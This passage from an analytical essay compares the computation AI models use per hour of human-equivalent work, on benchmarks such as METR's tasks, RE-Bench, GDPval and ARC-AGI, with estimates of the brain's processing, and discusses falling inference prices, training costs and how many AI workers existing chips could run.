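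high: 10^6 tokens × 6 × 10^11 FLOP = 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 17% of the brain budget

GPT-5 was therefore within the budget at the reference figure. The low estimate of its computation is also within the strictest budget, which assumes a brain equivalent to 10^13 FLOP/s, but the high estimate is 17 times that budget.

The successful runs were also cheap. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes METR's finding that more than 80% of them cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost, assuming pay of $143.61 an hour. The figure excludes failed runs. METR also scored most of the tasks automatically, and a program can pass its tests but still have faults a colleague would object to.

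A harder METR test, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. An average eight-hour run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens, and cost $123. METR paid its human experts about $1,855 for the same time. If the models were in the size range Epoch AI guesses for GPT-5, and reused no computation from earlier input, each run used between 10% and 61% of the computation estimated for a brain over eight hours. METR noted that proper caching could have made the runs much cheaper. With as much reuse as in the coding tasks above, the share would have been about 1% to 6%. The human experts scored slightly higher than the agents when both had eight hours.

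OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as a financial analysis or an engineering model, and other experts compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. *AI Trends 2025*, a slide deck, reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons.

A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, so a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would break even with a brain at about 240 million tokens. If the model used 10 million new tokens per task and 70.9% of its results were good enough, it would use about 6% of that number for each good result. The other 29% would be hard to find, and a client who has to check every analysis saves much less work than one would expect from the score.

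Newer models still fall short on some ordinary office work. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the organization's staff gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Token counts from those attempts therefore can't be used to estimate how much computing power human-level work needs.

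### Work that takes a brain or more

Computation per hour of human work can rise steeply as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated from METR's data, in figures discussed on Hacker News, that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3, from earlier in 2025, cost $350 per hour on 90-minute tasks, more than a person would have charged, and failed half of them.

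If all of GPT-5's $120 went on output tokens at $10 per million, it paid for 12 million tokens. Given Epoch AI's guesses about the model's size, generating them would take between a third of a brain's budget and twice that budget. The simulated network attack described earlier is comparable. It used 100 million tokens per attempt on a task that takes an expert about 20 hours, and three in ten attempts succeeded. That is nearly 17 million tokens per human hour for each success, though many of those tokens may have been cached.

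The most extreme well-documented case is from December 2024, when OpenAI tried an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the largest runs at about $3,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported that o3 produced 1,024 answers to each puzzle, using about 57 million tokens on each, and got 87.5% of the puzzles right.

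If a person needs five minutes for such a puzzle, the brain budget is 3 × 10^17 FLOP, and o3 used 19 to 114 times that much, under the same guesses about its size. With only six answers per puzzle, o3 still scored 75.7% and used about 330,000 tokens per puzzle, or 11% to 66% of the budget. Scoring 12 percentage points higher took over 170 times as much computation, so whether o3 needed more computation than a brain depended on which score counted as good enough.

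The next table compares these cases on one scale. The shares are based on the assumption that every closed model uses between 10^11 and 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

| Work | Tokens per human hour | Share of the brain budget | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one-hour software tasks | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.3% to 17% | Can do many of them |
| Agents on RE-Bench, eight hours | 3.7 million | 10% to 61% | Slightly below people |
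| o3 on ARC-AGI, six answers | 4 million | 11% to 66% | 75.7% correct |
| GPT-5, two-hour software tasks | 12 million | 33% to 200% | Fails many of them |
| o3 on ARC-AGI, 1,024 answers | 680 million | 1,900% to 11,400% | 87.5% correct |

At the reference figure, the first three rows are below a brain's computation, the fourth is near it and the last is far above it. These comparisons are uncertain because the brain figure could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. If a brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, even o3's largest runs used between a fifth of the budget and slightly more than all of it. If it performs 10^13, the RE-Bench agents used at least 10 times the budget. The order of the rows is more reliable, and it follows how hard the work is for the machine more closely than how long people need to do it.

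### Why a price is not a FLOP count

Companies publish prices more often than token counts, but dividing a bill by the price of computation can give a misleading estimate of the computation used. Mistral AI's prices illustrate the problem. The company charges $2.10 for a million output tokens, $0.70 for a million new input tokens and $0.07 for a million cached input tokens. The table compares what a dollar buys at those prices with what it buys from a chip rented at $2 an hour, the January 2026 H100 rate used earlier.

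| What a dollar buys | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Output from Mistral Large 4 | 480,000 | 5 × 10^16 |
| New input to Mistral Large 4 | 1.4 million | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Cached input to Mistral Large 4 | 14 million | Very little beyond attention |
| Half an hour of an H100 | – | 1.8 × 10^18 at full speed |

An output token costs three times as much as a new input token, though both take about the same arithmetic. The model writes its output one token at a time, and the chips have to read parameters from memory for each one, while they can process many input tokens together. A dollar spent on output buys about 1/36 of the FLOP that the chip could perform for a dollar of rent. Part of that difference is the provider's profit, and part is unused chip capacity.

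Spending on the coding agents in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* was also out of proportion to the computation they used. At the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, cached input made up 27% to 38% of the spending, though the model had already done nearly all the computation for it. Output made up at least half of the spending but only 35% to 45% of the tokens that needed new computation.

Published costs per task may also leave out some runs. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for professional work, averages the cost of each task's completed trials and then averages across tasks. It excludes trials that crashed and tasks with no completed trial. When a model has no matching price, the paper uses the price of another version or of models of similar size. These choices are sensible for comparing models, but crashed trials also use computation.

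Closed models are the hardest to compare with a brain. Epoch AI's guesses for GPT-5 differ by a factor of six, even before accounting for uncertainty about prices. At Mistral AI's rates, a $100 bill could mean 1.4 brain-hours of computation if it was all for output, or about 4 if it was all for new input. With a closed model, we also don't know the provider's profit, so we can use a bill to tell whether the model probably used far less or far more computation than a brain, but not which used more when the amounts are close.

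### Falling prices and rising bills

Most evidence on whether AI's computation per task is rising or falling is measured in dollars. Gundlach and colleagues collected old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

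Part of this came from cheaper chips and from competition that reduced profits, rather than from doing less computation. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models whose parameters anyone can download, which many companies can offer at close to cost, and then removed the fall in hardware prices. That left a factor of about 3 a year, and only this part brings a program closer to the brain budget. It is faster than the factor of 1.7 calculated earlier from training efficiency and Cotra's rule, and is better evidence because it comes from the cost of running models.

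The average combines very different rates, however. On a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and by a factor of only 1.7 for the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers used larger models and longer chains of reasoning. On the science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. Any given score gets cheaper to reach, even as developers pay more to reach higher ones.

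Ord emphasises rising costs, arguing that much recent progress has come from training models to make use of longer reasoning, which users have to pay for on every task. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts much of this. He agrees that when a model can solve a task with more computation, letting it run longer is often more efficient than training it further by trial and error. He also agrees that such training enables models to do new tasks largely by letting them use longer outputs productively.

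Denain disagrees about how long the burden will last. He thinks there is little data on this kind of training, and that the training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his other main reply, that the cost of any given ability falls so fast that expensive tasks soon become cheap. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

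The cost of using AI can rise without AI becoming less efficient compared with people. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that costs can rise because models are doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or because models need more computation for the same amount of human work. Suppose a model goes from one-hour tasks using a million tokens to ten-hour tasks using 10 million. Each task costs ten times as much, but the brain budget is also ten times as large, so the model uses the same share of it.

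Ord's figures for GPT-5 show both effects. The two-hour task takes a person 2.7 times as long as the 45-minute one but cost about 25 times as much, so the cost per human hour rose by a factor of about 9. That rise is a real movement towards the ceiling, within a single model, as the work approached the limit of what the model could do. A better model may do the same two-hour task easily, so Denain's falling prices and Ord's steep costs can both be right.

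The most recent studies disagree more sharply. A September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token at a constant level of ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last seven months.

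Much of the difference between Emberson and Roodman's results and Zhu's comes from what they measured. Emberson and Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach each level of ability, across different models and amounts of reasoning. Zhu estimated how list prices varied with ability across the whole market. The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens it uses. If tokens become 40% cheaper but a model uses twice as many, the task costs 20% more.

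Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The estimates ranged from a substantial fall to a substantial rise, and none was statistically distinguishable from no change. The main problem was that Zhu had only one set of token counts, measured in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper, and says the data can't be used to test Emberson and Roodman's finding because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on its list of cheapest options.

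There is good evidence that the cost of running AI systems to reach a fixed benchmark score has fallen severalfold each year, and reasonable evidence that the computation needed has fallen by about a factor of 3 each year. Nobody has shown similar declines for whole jobs.

### Spreading the cost of training

So far the comparison has left out training, as the brain budget leaves out a person's upbringing. The largest published estimate for a training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, looks enormous beside an hour's work, but many copies of the system share it. In working years of 2,000 hours, it comes to:

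5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 2,000 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 70,000 brain work-years

If copies of the system complete 7,000 work-years before the developer replaces it, training adds ten brains' worth of computation to each work-year. Over 70,000 work-years it adds one brain's worth, and over 7 million it adds a hundredth. A system with millions of users can reach 70,000 work-years quickly, while one trained for a small specialist market may never reach that total.

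A single training run leaves out the experiments developers run and the models they train but never release. Epoch AI estimates that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments. If we count all the training and experiments as part of the work the models did, the computation per task is about 2.3 times as high. GPT-5's share on one-hour software tasks would rise from 0.3–17% of a brain's budget to 0.6–38%.

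The ratio of computation used in training to computation used in work is very different for people and AI systems. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes calculates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as her brain uses in one year of work. He contrasts this with a claim by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that this ratio might be "several hundred million" for AI.

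Current figures suggest a smaller factor than Karnofsky's, though still a huge one. If a system used as much computation per hour of work as GPT-5 does on one-hour software tasks, it would need 2 × 10^19 to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP for a work-year. Training it with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 400,000 to 25 million times as much computation.

Byrnes mentions one proposed explanation. The rules that developers use to match training data to a model's size imply that something as large as a brain should learn for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before that. He thinks there is probably some truth in this but is somewhat sceptical that it is most of the answer, partly because he thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than the explanation requires.

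The brain's advantage is reduced because every engineer has to grow up separately. Twenty years, including sleep, is about 175,000 hours, or 88 work-years. Over a 40-year career, that adds about 2.2 brain-hours of upbringing to each hour of work. A system with the largest training run would match that ratio of training to work once its copies had done about 32,000 work-years, and its ratio would keep falling as they did more.

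### How many workers existing chips could run

Barnett's estimate of ten million workers, described earlier, divided the world's computing power by a brain's. A later method counts tokens instead. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day after allowing for idle capacity. From this and ChatGPT's usage, it estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

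The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens match a day of human work. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

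Dividing by the brain's computation gives a much smaller number:

10^25 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 350,000 workers

Epoch AI puts this figure at about 100,000 because it assumes that each brain runs all day and night. With equal working days, the token method gives 20 times as many workers as the brain method, so each of the 7 million would use about 5% of a brain's processing. That is within the range calculated above for GPT-5 on one-hour tasks. The chips could run 350,000 workers if each used the whole budget, so that number would be a minimum for software that met the practical bound.

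Milkweed made a similar estimate for the whole world. From METR's costs, he calculated that an hour of expert work took about $6 of computation, which he took to be half the price of an hour on an H100. By that estimate, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia's customers had at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, compared with about a billion knowledge workers. But at a rent of $2 an hour, $6 pays for three hours on an H100, and the same chips could do the work of only 1.3 million people. The sixfold difference comes entirely from converting dollars into computation.

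Counting the tokens that chips can produce avoids that step. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second in late 2025, depending on how much text each request contains, if they ran a model similar to the open model Kimi K2.6. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to a million tokens, that would be enough to do the work of between about 2 million and 700 million people at a time. No single company could run all of these AI workers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing power is probably outside the leading developers.

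These numbers are growing quickly, and not only because companies are buying more FLOP/s. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to November 2026, while its computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, because running agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's page on AI's economic impact includes an October 2026 forecast that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they use the most advanced models, or billions if they use efficient open ones. An agent here is a running copy of a model, which may do an hour of human work in a few minutes or fail to finish it.

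All of these estimates assume that the work resembles the tasks used to measure token use. The estimate of 7 million workers for OpenAI assumes that each uses about 340,000 tokens an hour. If every hour took 12 million tokens, as Ord's figures suggest for GPT-5 on two-hour software tasks, the same chips would support about 200,000 workers, which is fewer than the brain method gives. If one hour in ten took 12 million tokens and the rest took 340,000, they would support about 1.6 million.
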